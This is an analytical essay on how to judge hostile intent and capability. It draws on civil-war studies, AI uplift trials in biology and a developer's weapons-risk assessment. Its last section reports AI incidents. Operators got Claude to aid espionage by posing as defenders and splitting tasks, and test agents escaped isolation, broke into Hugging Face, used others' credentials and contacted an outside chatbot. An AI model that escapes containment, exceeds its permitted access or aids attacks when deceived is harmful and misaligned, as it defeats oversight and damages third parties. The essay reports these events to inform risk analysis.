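Chance that a war starts within five years = e^W / (1 + e^W)

An average country has a W of −2.04, which gives an 11.5% chance of civil war. If the share of its boys in secondary school is ten percentage points higher, W falls to −2.36 and the chance to 8.6%. The chance is about 1% for an otherwise average country that exports no raw materials and 22% for one whose raw-material exports are worth a third of its national income. Just after a civil war, the chance of another is 32%, and it then falls by about one percentage point a year.

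Collier and Hoeffler dropped inequality, political rights, religious divisions and ethnic polarisation from their model because these grievance measures added too little. The only grievance measure they kept was ethnic dominance, meaning that the largest group made up between 45% and 90% of the population. Ethnic dominance nearly doubled the risk. When they tested a pure opportunity model directly against a pure grievance model, the opportunity model explained more, but they couldn't reject either in favour of the other.

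Collier and Hoeffler also couldn't observe anyone's motives. A gang that wants diamonds and a movement that wants justice both need money, recruits and somewhere to hide, so they look the same in this kind of data. An earlier version of the study, *Greed and grievance in civil wars* (Collier and Hoeffler, 2002), had concluded that greed "considerably outperforms grievance". By 2004 they wrote of opportunity instead, and accepted that their evidence did not show rebels to be criminals. This substantial retreat was sensible, because we can't infer what rebels want from where rebellions start.

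Fearon and Laitin reached a similar result with a lower threshold of 1,000 deaths over a whole conflict. In their data, an otherwise typical country that was poorer than 90% of the others had an 18% chance of a civil war starting within a decade, compared with 11% for one with the median income and 1% for one richer than 90% of the others. Mountains roughly doubled the risk, and the odds of war were about five times higher in a state's first two years of independence. Countries with more ethnic groups had more civil wars, but they also tended to be poorer, and the relationship disappeared once Fearon and Laitin controlled for income. Democracy, income inequality and discrimination against minority languages or religions made no clear difference either.

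Fearon and Laitin prefer the explanation that a long and destructive war may need only 500 to 2,000 active guerrillas. A force that small doesn't need a popular cause, but it must know its villages well enough to threaten potential informers, and the government must be too weak to find it. Almost any country has 500 angry young men, so the average level of anger is a poor predictor of where they will manage to fight.

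For many years before the Second World War, the European empires faced little active rebellion, although their colonies were as ethnically divided and mountainous as they were later. The war left the imperial governments much weaker, and the new United Nations system supported independence movements. Uprisings followed, and Fearon and Laitin see no sudden increase in oppression after the war that would explain them.

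### Whether rebels appear wherever they can

Collier, Hoeffler and Rohner (2009), in *Beyond greed and grievance*, proposed that rebellion will occur wherever it is financially and militarily feasible. On this view, the motive depends on which organisation rebels first, and it could be religious, political or commercial.

"Beyond Greed and Grievance: Feasibility and Civil War" stresses how expensive rebellion is. The Tamil Tigers, a fairly small rebel group in Sri Lanka, spent an estimated $200–350 million a year, while Britain's Conservative Party, then a well-funded opposition party, spent about $50 million. Most groups that hate their government could never raise enough money to fight it.

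Their data covered 84 outbreaks of war between 1960 and 2004, of which 71 had enough information for the main analysis. France in effect guaranteed the security of governments in its former African colonies until the late 1990s. These countries had a 2.6% chance of civil war in a five-year period, while similar countries without the French connection would have had an 8.2% chance. A French garrison makes a rebellion less likely to succeed without obviously making people less resentful, so this result supports feasibility over grievance as an explanation for civil war. Fearon and Laitin found no such advantage among former French colonies as a whole, which makes French law or administration a less likely explanation.

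The rest of the evidence for feasibility is weaker. Two other new measures, mountainous terrain and the share of young men in the population, pointed in the expected direction but were not statistically significant in the main model. In 2004 Collier and Hoeffler had found that ethnic and religious diversity made countries safer as long as no group was dominant, but with the new data, doubling the measure of diversity from 18% to 36% raised the risk from 4.6% to 6.7%. Fearon and Laitin found no effect of diversity or raw-material exports.

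All three studies found that poorer countries had more civil wars. Collier and Hoeffler suggest this is because poverty makes recruits cheap, whereas Fearon and Laitin think poverty mainly indicates a government with weak police and few roads. People also resent being poor.

### Who is shut out of power

Perhaps grievance did badly because researchers had measured it badly. Cederman, Wimmer and Min (2010), in *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?*, object that much of this research relies on a country's ethnic make-up, which may have little to do with who governs it. A common measure is fractionalisation, the chance that two people picked at random belong to different groups:

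Fractionalisation = 1 − the sum of the squares of the groups' shares

Imagine two countries, each with one group that makes up 60% of the population and another that makes up 40%. Both have a fractionalisation of 1 − 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.48. In the first country, the groups share the cabinet and the army. In the second, the smaller group runs everything and no member of the larger one can become a judge or an officer. The second country has a much more obvious source of grievance, but its fractionalisation is the same.

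Cederman and colleagues asked country experts which ethnic groups mattered politically and how much access each had to state power between 1946 and 2005. They found that groups were more likely to come into conflict with the government when they were excluded from power, especially if they had lost it recently. Conflict was also more likely when a group had a greater capacity to mobilise or had fought before.

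An older data set, Minorities at Risk, had given mixed results on whether discrimination leads to rebellion. Cederman and colleagues suspect this was because it largely left out groups in power, so researchers couldn't properly compare them with excluded groups. The data set was also a poor fit for countries where a minority ruled the majority.

Wimmer, Cederman and Min used the new data to compare whole countries. They agreed with Fearon and Laitin that highly diverse societies are no more prone to conflict, but found more armed rebellion against states that excluded large parts of the population because of their ethnicity.

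The usual measure of inequality compares individuals, so it gives the same figure whether the poor are scattered across a country or all belong to one ethnic group. Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch (2011), in *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War*, compared the wealth of ethnic groups and found that, in highly unequal societies, both rich and poor groups fought more often than groups near the average. The result for rich groups is a reason not to equate grievance with hardship. A rich region may resent paying for the rest of the country, or may simply want to keep its money.

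| Study | Data | Main measures of grievance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collier and Hoeffler | 79 wars, 1960–1999 | Inequality, political rights, ethnic and religious make-up | Only ethnic dominance mattered |
| Fearon and Laitin | 127 wars, 1945–1999 | Ethnic and religious make-up, inequality, democracy, discrimination by language or religion | No clear effect |
| Collier and colleagues | 84 wars, 1960–2004 | Ethnic and religious make-up, political rights | Diversity raised the risk, democracy had no clear effect |
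| Cederman and colleagues | Ethnic groups worldwide, 1946–2005 | Each group's access to state power | Excluded groups rebelled more |

The choice of measure therefore explains much of the disagreement, though the studies also address somewhat different questions. Fearon and Laitin mainly ask which countries have civil wars, while Cederman and colleagues ask which groups fight their governments. A condition common to most countries can't explain why only some have wars, but it may still explain which groups fight in them. Ethnic exclusion also can't account for every rebellion, since Fearon and Laitin classed about a third of the wars they studied as not ethnic.

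The criticism of Fearon and Laitin is also a little unfair, because they did test some forms of discrimination directly, such as whether the state recognised a minority's language. But a group whose language is recognised may still have no ministers or generals, and exclusion from those posts seems more likely than language policy to matter to people who might lead a revolt.

The evidence linking exclusion to rebellion is hard to interpret, partly because a ruler may shut out a group he already expects to rebel. Philip Roessler has argued that African rulers sometimes excluded groups to prevent coups, accepting a higher risk of civil war in return. Experts who know that a group rebelled may also be more likely to remember it as excluded.

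These researchers measured conditions that might produce a grievance, in the sense of a belief that somebody has done wrong, but none measured the belief itself. Even the study that most supported grievance as an explanation found that a group's capacity to mobilise also mattered, so an analyst who tracked only grievances or only capability would miss part of the danger.

### Conflicting interests between states

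In studies of war between states, the harder thing to measure is conflicting interests. According to Fearon's bargaining model, a conflict of interest can't cause a war by itself, but it might still make one more likely. Many researchers estimate it by comparing how two governments vote at the United Nations or which alliances they join. Curtis Signorino and Jeffrey Ritter proposed a popular formula in 1999:

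Similarity = 1 − 2 × (total difference ÷ largest possible difference)

Suppose two states vote on ten resolutions. They vote the same way on seven. On two others, one state votes yes and the other abstains, and on the last they take opposite sides. If an abstention counts as one step from a yes and a no counts as two, the total difference is 4 out of a possible 20, or 0.2. The similarity is 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6, on a scale from −1 for constant opposition to 1 for constant agreement.

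In "The Capitalist Peace" (2007), Erik Gartzke used UN votes to measure how similar states' interests were. Pairs of states that voted more alike had fewer military disputes, and so did pairs with developed economies and open financial markets. He argued that these factors accounted for much of the peace between democracies that others had credited to democracy itself. Critics of his earlier work argued that democracy and trade shape how states vote, so controlling for votes may hide part of the effect of democracy and trade on conflict.

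UN votes are only a rough guide to what two governments might fight over. Two neighbours that claim the same valley may vote the same way on nearly everything because the valley never comes up for a vote. A change in the agenda can also make two states appear to have drifted apart when neither has changed its mind, for example if the General Assembly spends a year on a subject that divides them.

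Douglas Lemke and Suzanne Werner combined motive and capability in a 1996 study of great powers and South American states. They started from power transition theory, which holds that war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger has become about as strong as the leading state, because a much weaker challenger can't expect to win and a satisfied one has no reason to fight. Lemke and Werner used the speed of each challenger's military buildup to estimate its commitment to changing the existing order. They found that war was more likely when the two sides were about equally strong and the challenger was arming unusually quickly.

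This fits the idea that motive and means matter together, but the study's measure of motive, rapid arming, is also a measure of growing capability. A frightened state may arm just as quickly as an ambitious one, as the security dilemma predicts. The study is therefore better evidence that rapid arming near parity is dangerous than that the arming state wants a war.

### How leaders and intelligence agencies read intent

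Keren Yarhi-Milo (2013) examined how governments decide what a rival intends, drawing on about 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. She compared British assessments of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, the Carter administration's view of the Soviet Union as relations worsened in the late 1970s, and the Reagan administration's view as the Cold War ended.

Leaders and intelligence agencies relied on different evidence about adversaries' intentions. Leaders relied on their existing beliefs and on vivid information, especially from personal meetings, and sometimes ignored actions that involved sacrifice or risk, which theorists would consider more revealing. Neville Chamberlain came back from his first meeting with Hitler in 1938 thinking Hitler would keep his word. Ronald Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped persuade him that Soviet aims had changed. Advisers in the same government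 could also disagree about the same events, as Jimmy Carter's secretary of state and national security adviser did over Soviet involvement in Africa.

Intelligence agencies gave much more weight to weapons when judging the other side's intentions, because they had spent years collecting information on its missiles, tanks and aircraft and knew these best. In practice, then, the estimates of intent and capability in the threat formula may both come from the same count of missiles, and an analyst who multiplies them would partly be counting the missiles twice.

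Yarhi-Milo's comparison doesn't show that either personal impressions or weapons counts are generally a better guide to intentions. Chamberlain and Reagan both trusted their personal impressions, but Chamberlain was disastrously wrong about Hitler, while Reagan was closer to the truth about Gorbachev than many officials who relied on warhead counts. She studied only three cases, all of them Western governments assessing a major power. Still, the pattern is worrying for anyone assessing a rival's AI programme, because AI models are harder to count than missiles and a friendly meeting with a company's chief executive is easy to arrange.

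### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had the intent to commit mass murder and the money that most people with that intent lack. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, prophesied an apocalyptic war. The cult had thousands of followers, including trained scientists, and assets that were probably worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Zhang estimates that its sarin programme alone cost more than a thousand times as much as almost any jihadist plot in his data.

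The cult tried biological weapons first. From 1990 it attempted to spread botulinum toxin, and in 1993 it sprayed anthrax from a rooftop in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody is known to have died from these attempts. Scientists later identified the anthrax as a strain used to vaccinate animals.

Its chemists had more success, and in June 1994 members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. The cult also built a factory to make about 70 tonnes of the gas, but leaks and faulty equipment kept it from working as planned. In March 1995, expecting a police raid, members hurriedly made a small, impure batch and released it on the Tokyo underground by puncturing plastic bags. They killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, a tiny fraction of the harm 70 tonnes might have done.

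Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 study, attributed much of the failure to a lack of practical knowledge. The cult could buy equipment and read published research, but its scientists had little experience of making such weapons, and Asahara valued loyalty over competence. The cult had high intent and ample funds but a large gap in one part of its capability.

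An AI system might have helped with some of these problems, for example by catching a mistake that an experienced scientist would have noticed. It could hardly have fixed a leaking plant or held off the police. We can't infer from one cult in the 1990s how often such groups fail for lack of advice and how often for lack of hands-on skill.

Signs of intent were also visible in this case. Asahara had talked about sarin in sermons before the Tokyo attack, claiming that enemies were using it on his followers. But many small religious groups predict the end of the world, and almost none build a chemical weapons factory.

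### Looking for one attacker in ten thousand

Such a group is hard to pick out partly because of arithmetic. Suppose there are a million actors, such as religious groups or customers of an AI company, and one in 10,000 will attack. Suppose also that a screening test correctly classifies 99% of attackers and 99% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 99 | 1 | 100 |
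| Everyone else | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

The test finds 99 of the 100 attackers, but it also flags 9,999 harmless actors. The chance that a flagged actor is an attacker is:

99 ÷ 10,098 = 0.98%

So only about one flagged actor in 100 is a real attacker, even though the test is almost always right. Half of the flagged actors would be real attackers only if the test wrongly flagged no more than about one harmless actor in 10,000.

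The test is still useful. A positive result raises the chance that an actor is an attacker from 0.01% to nearly 1%, which could justify asking a customer to prove that she works at a real laboratory, but not arresting her or treating her as an adversary.

A second test can help a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If it is also right 99% of the time, it will again flag about 98 attackers and 100 harmless actors, so roughly half of those flagged twice will be attackers. But the mistakes are often related. A vaccine researcher who sets off one filter by asking about a dangerous virus will probably set off the next one for the same reason.

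Even the 99% is optimistic, because a test can be checked on so few known attackers. Suppose investigators have records of twenty attackers and the test catches them all. A test that caught only 86% of attackers would also do this about 5% of the time, so a perfect result leaves real doubt about whether the test reaches 99%.

Civil wars are more common than mass-casualty terrorism, so predicting them produces a smaller share of false alarms, though still a large one. Fearon and Laitin estimated that poor countries had an 18% risk of civil war within ten years. A forecaster who predicted a war in every country with that risk would be wrong about four times in five.

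### Carrying the record over to advanced AI

The opportunity studies suggest watching for changes in what people with grievances can do, because there are nearly always people with grievances. But their estimates come from wars in which rebels needed hundreds of recruits, who had to eat, could desert and might inform. If software did some of the recruits' work, rebels would need fewer of them. A government could also use AI to search phone records and aerial photographs for people it has never been able to find. The studies don't show which effect would be larger, because neither side had these tools in the wars they cover.

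Advanced AI could also change which factor is the better predictor. Imagine 1,000 groups, of which 10 have the means to do great harm and 500 have a serious grievance, including half of those with the means. If a group attacks when it has both, five groups attack. They make up half of the groups with the means but only 1% of those with a grievance, so an analyst would learn far more by asking about means than about grievances.

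Now suppose that AI gives the means to 900 of the groups. There are then 450 attackers, and grievance is a better predictor of attack than means. A group with a grievance has a 90% chance of attacking, while a group with the means has a 50% chance, barely above the 45% for all groups. So anyone who concluded from twentieth-century civil wars that grievance hardly matters could be badly mistaken if dangerous capabilities become widespread. These numbers are invented, and real groups with both a grievance and the means often do nothing, but the same reversal could occur with more realistic figures.

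The record is much less informative about private firms. The researchers compared countries, ethnic groups and pairs of states, and counted a conflict as a civil war only if organised forces on both sides killed people. If a company carelessly released a hacking tool and criminals used it to shut down a city's hospitals, none of these data sets would include the event, even if many patients died.

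## Experiments on judging intent and measuring capability

Historical records rarely show what would have happened if a rival had differed in just one respect, but experiments let researchers change one thing at a time. To study how people judge intent, researchers describe an imaginary country and ask how dangerous it seems. To study capability, they give some people an AI system and compare their performance with that of people without it.

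### How people judge a rival's intent

Tomz and Weeks (2013), in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, ran experiments within opinion polls in the United States and the United Kingdom. Respondents read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and said whether they would support a strike on its nuclear sites. Tomz and Weeks randomly chose which respondents read that the country was a democracy. The groups should therefore have been alike in other ways, so differences in their answers probably came from the description.

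In an experiment with about 2,000 people, support for a strike was more than ten percentage points lower when the country was a democracy. Respondents saw the democracy as less of a threat and had more moral doubts about attacking it. Their expectations about the negative consequences of a strike or its chance of success made much less difference.

Respondents were inferring the country's intentions from its form of government, which Rosato considers an unreliable guide. Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2024), in *Separate but Unequal*, attribute the effect of the word "democracy" to ethnocentrism, a preference for one's own ethnic group, and to Americans' tendency to picture a democracy as a mostly white country. If they are right, the word could also make an official less worried about a country for reasons that have little to do with how it is governed.

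*Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* reports a large survey experiment in which people in China showed the same reluctance to use force against democracies as people in democracies have shown. In survey experiments in Brazil and China, however, United Nations approval affected support for force more than whether the target state was a democracy. Once researchers accounted for that approval, Chinese respondents no longer seemed to distinguish between democracies and other states.

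People may also misjudge how their own country looks from outside. In 2024 Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek published parallel survey experiments in China and the United States on the security dilemma, in which a state's defensive measures frighten its rival. They found security-dilemma thinking among the public in both countries. Asking people to consider the other side's point of view helped less than scholars had assumed, and could backfire when people felt that the rival threatened their identity or goals.

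Experiments can now use language models in place of people to judge intent. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The models predicted their opponent's next move, announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They sometimes used the announcements to deceive. Payne could compare each prediction and announcement with what happened, whereas historians seldom have such complete evidence about real leaders. But 21 games between three models are too few to show how well such systems would judge a real government's intent, and a real government may not behave like a language model.

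### How an uplift trial works

Researchers measure uplift by randomly dividing similar people into two groups and giving both the same task. Both groups can use the internet, but only one can use AI.

Uplift ratio = success rate with AI ÷ success rate without AI

If 10% of people succeed without AI and 20% succeed with it, the ratio of success rates is 2. The group without AI needs internet access because attackers have it, and a model that only repeats what attackers could easily look up gives them little extra help.

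The result applies only to people like those who took part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model affects three kinds of people differently:

| Participants | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio | Extra successes per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year students | 1% | 2% | 2 | 1 |
| Doctoral researchers | 30% | 60% | 2 | 30 |
| Specialists | 95% | 96% | 1.01 | 1 |

An evaluator who tested only specialists would conclude that the model makes little difference. Testing only students would give the right ratio for doctoral researchers, but the evaluator would badly underestimate how many more of them would succeed with the model. In proposing the six-attribute attacker profiles, Zhang warns that decision-makers often rely on these trials without a clear idea of where the results stop applying.

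### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest and longest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. They worked alone, with a virus that isn't known to cause disease, on tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from a known genetic sequence.

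The researchers set goals but gave no instructions for reaching them. Participants had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI. Then 77 people received access to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

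The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain.

Because so few people succeeded, the trial could not estimate the size of the effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the uplift ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Doubling the odds of success would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a trial of this size would detect an effect that large only 36% of the time.

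Other results slightly favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, but among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 80% and 63%, a significant difference. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner and did better on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across four tasks.

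When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that AI would make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, partly because there had been so few successes, so it deserves less weight than their preregistered measure. It still suggests that these models are unlikely to give novices a large benefit.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a hand movement is easier to copy from a video than from a written description. In the DNA task, the models often gave incorrect sequences, and people with AI requested the right materials no more often than people without it. Those who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

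### Questions on a screen

A study by the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity group SecureBio and others had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. (This Zhang did not write the attacker profiles.) Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, switching between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Another 47 with scientific backgrounds and programming experience mostly did one longer task each, either with AI or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

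After adjustment for differences among participants and questions, accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to more than 17% with it. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds:

Odds = chance of success ÷ chance of failure

A rise in accuracy from 5% to 18% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 4.2 but the accuracy by only 3.6, which is still a large improvement. On a test of practical problem-solving in virology, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts without AI scored 22%.

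Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time. The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a test of molecular biology, the models alone scored 49%, and novices using them scored 25%. The novices may therefore have got less out of the models than more skilled users would.

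Only ten people took the written tests, and some participants across the study had experience testing language models, so they may not represent ordinary novices. About 90% of those with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, though they may still have had some.

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices | 57 novices |
| Work | Hands-on laboratory tasks | Questions and coding on a computer |
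| Time | 39 four-hour sessions | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Success without AI | 6.6% completed the core tasks | About 5% accuracy |
| Success with AI | 5.2% completed the core tasks | More than 17% accuracy |

### Why both can be right

The two teams used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so better AI is unlikely to explain the difference. The tasks were probably more important, because people can copy a model's answer to a question about growing cells, but to grow the cells they must also keep them alive.

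AI may also help less when people already have the sources they need or have time to find them. In one of the computer tests, both groups received the scientific paper they needed. People with AI scored 53% and people without it scored 58%, which is not a clear difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI helped so little because nobody had to search for the paper, though there was also a mistake in the test's instructions. In the laboratory trial, people without AI had eight weeks to find papers and videos themselves.

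Some invented numbers show how these effects could combine. Suppose an attacker needs a correct plan and then has to carry it out. After an afternoon's research, a novice has a 5% chance of a correct plan without AI and a 17% chance with it. After eight weeks, the chances are 80% and 90%. If the laboratory work then succeeds 7% of the time, the overall chances after eight weeks are:

- Without AI: 0.80 × 0.07 = 5.6%
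- With AI: 0.90 × 0.07 = 6.3%

In a group of 77, that increase amounts to about half an extra success, which is far too small for a trial to detect. But if the same model helped someone whose laboratory work succeeds 90% of the time, their overall chance of success would rise from 72% to 81%. A trial that finds little benefit for novices is therefore poor evidence about how much the model would help skilled scientists.

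The trial by Hong and colleagues is also poor evidence about later models. They note that newer biology tools make far fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences, and such errors were one of the obstacles their participants faced. They caution against using their result to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do. The trial also excluded buying materials and setting up a laboratory, either of which could stop a real attacker before the first experiment.

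### When the actor is a state programme

In February 2026 Anthropic assessed whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It judged that the model had not reached this threshold, but said the conclusion was less clear than it would have liked. It also repeated an earlier warning that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult".

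This was partly because the model did so well on automated tests that the tests could no longer show it fell short. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had a limited understanding of the actors, the capabilities that mattered to them and how those capabilities would translate into real danger, which it attributed partly to restricted access to information.

The company therefore relied mainly on expert assessments and on trials with trained scientists. In one trial, twenty people with doctorates in molecular biology had up to 20 hours over three days to devise new biological procedures. Participants with AI scored about twice as high as those with only the internet, but the graders didn't broadly consider any plan highly creative or likely to succeed.

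In the other trial, doctoral-level experts wrote instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus. Those who used Opus 4.6 made an average of 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18. Anthropic had decided that it could no longer use the trial to rule out the threshold if the average was below 1.8, a cutoff it had lowered from 4.5 after consulting experts. Lowering the cutoff makes a worrying result less likely, which is a reason for caution, but 6.6 is above both figures.

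People using the previous model, Opus 4.5, made fewer errors (5.6 on average), but they had four days instead of three, so the trial can't separate the effect of the model from that of the extra day.

A scientist working for three days is a weak substitute for a state programme, which may have many specialists, its own laboratories and years to work. Evaluators can't recruit scientists from a secret state weapons programme, because the government running it is breaking international agreements and has good reason to hide it. Even if those scientists did take part, a realistic test of their work would itself be weapons development.

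Even a government's cooperation wouldn't solve the statistical problem, because a randomised trial needs many similar participants. Evaluators would have to find dozens of comparable programmes and give AI to half of them. They would also have to know what the others could achieve without it, which is the sort of information governments classify.

Government experts can fill part of the gap. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation spent a week testing Opus 4.6 with other government partners, partly to check whether it could suggest accurate laboratory procedures to experts. American nuclear officials also test Anthropic's models, but to protect secrets they give the company only general guidance and summary measurements. Anthropic may therefore learn that a model is a concern without learning exactly which part of a weapons programme it would help.

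The trials could understate the risk, because a well-equipped team could use experiments to find and correct a critical error that might defeat one scientist with a written plan. They could also overstate it, because a programme that already employs leading specialists may gain less from a model than an isolated scientist does.

A state might also use a modified version of the model that Anthropic tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, explains that the company removed some training data to weaken dangerous capabilities, and that a sophisticated actor with the model's weights could plausibly reverse the effect with further training.

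### From ability to willingness

The *Risk Report* divides the danger from new chemical and biological weapons into three events: a well-resourced actor attempts to make one, the attempt succeeds, and somebody uses the weapon or releases it by accident. Anthropic considers each event plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely. Uplift trials provide evidence about the second event. Participants attempt the task because researchers ask them to, and those in Hong and colleagues' trial were paid by the hour.

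Whether people attempt something may also depend on how easy they think it is. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with AI were more confident at every stage than novices without it, but their confidence was often misplaced. When they reported complete confidence, their accuracy averaged only about 45%, compared with about 35% for equally confident novices without AI.

Between the second and eighth weeks in the laboratory, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. AI might therefore lead some novices to start attempts that they would later abandon or fail to complete. Even a failed attempt can be dangerous, as Aum Shinrikyo's hurried and impure batch of sarin showed.

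But being sure of an answer about viruses is very different from deciding to kill people. No ethics board would approve a trial that tested whether AI made volunteers more willing to kill.

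## What recorded AI attacks and breaches show about whose intent counts

Real attacks provide some evidence about willingness that experiments can't, because somebody chose to carry them out. When the attacker uses an AI system, however, the intentions of at least three parties may matter: the developer, whoever gave the system its task, and perhaps the system itself. The hostile party was fairly easy to identify in a 2025 espionage campaign, but not in several breaches in 2026.

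### A campaign with a human spy behind it

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group was using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and banned the accounts.

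The company estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to attack and decided which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes. But those few minutes included the decisions that made the operation espionage, so the operator's intent is still the one that counts.

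The comparison also fits Claude's part, because the locksmith may think the burglar owns the house. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to take part in attacks, so the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude it was helping to test defences. They also split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. If Claude had any view of what it was doing, it probably thought it was working for a defender.

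The usual categories fit this case well. An analyst using the STIX standard would record the group as a spy or a nation-state and Claude as its tool. Anthropic wanted to sell a useful product and tried to stop the group, so nobody needs to ask whether the developer was hostile.

The attribution to China is less secure. Anthropic calls the group Chinese and state-sponsored, but its report doesn't set out the evidence for either claim. Anthropic describes a well-resourced, professional operation against targets that a government might want to spy on, and says the group seems to have passed its access to other teams for longer-term use. These details are consistent with an intelligence service, but they don't show which one. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that the report made bold claims without evidence that others could verify. Security companies often publish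 technical traces of an attack, such as the internet addresses it came from, so that others can search their own networks for them, but Anthropic's report included none.

Anthropic found that the group relied mostly on free, public tools, and warns that less experienced and less well-funded groups could now run attacks on this scale. If the company is right, the scale of an attack is weaker evidence than it used to be that a state is behind it. That uncertainty matters to a government considering sanctions, but less to a threat model based only on hostile intent, because whoever ran the campaign meant to steal.

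### A breach that nobody ordered

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products so that the tests would show the models' full ability. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but between 11 and 13 July some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

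The direct harm was fairly limited. OpenAI says in its technical report that agents obtained credentials and some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected to ExploitGym or a similar test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's investigators had to reconstruct about 17,600 actions. Co-founder Thomas Wolf later said that no critical data had been stolen, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*.

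Wolf also said that Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work, and it had to use an open model instead. The spies in 2025, by contrast, got help from a commercial model by posing as defenders. A model that sees only the text of a request has little evidence of the requester's intent.

OpenAI calls its agents' actions "unintended", and the published investigations give no reason to think that anyone at the company wanted a break-in. Whether OpenAI should have expected one is a separate question, and its own chronology is uncomfortable reading:

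- By 26 May, agents in training had got onto the internet without permission, and an internal team had noticed some of this.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents in an ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that the test could continue.
- On 5 July, after an outage, investigators found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July.
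- On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems. It connected the two the next day.

The later investigation also found that agents had used strangers' Hugging Face credentials as early as May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the warnings could have prompted an earlier response.

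This looks more like carelessly risking harm than foreseeing it, although that depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's. One team had seen agents reach the internet. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents didn't know that the agents were communicating or understand why it mattered. People in a company can collectively have all the information needed to foresee a harm without any one of them connecting it.

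That excuse is weaker for anything that happened after July. On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging inadequate testing and safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, though it had publicly reported only 27 incidents. IBTimes UK points out that this doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks. Some of the alleged incidents involved Australian government websites, the Wikimedia Foundation and RubyGems, a library of shared code. In another, on 20 September, an agent left its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours. No court has yet tested these claims.

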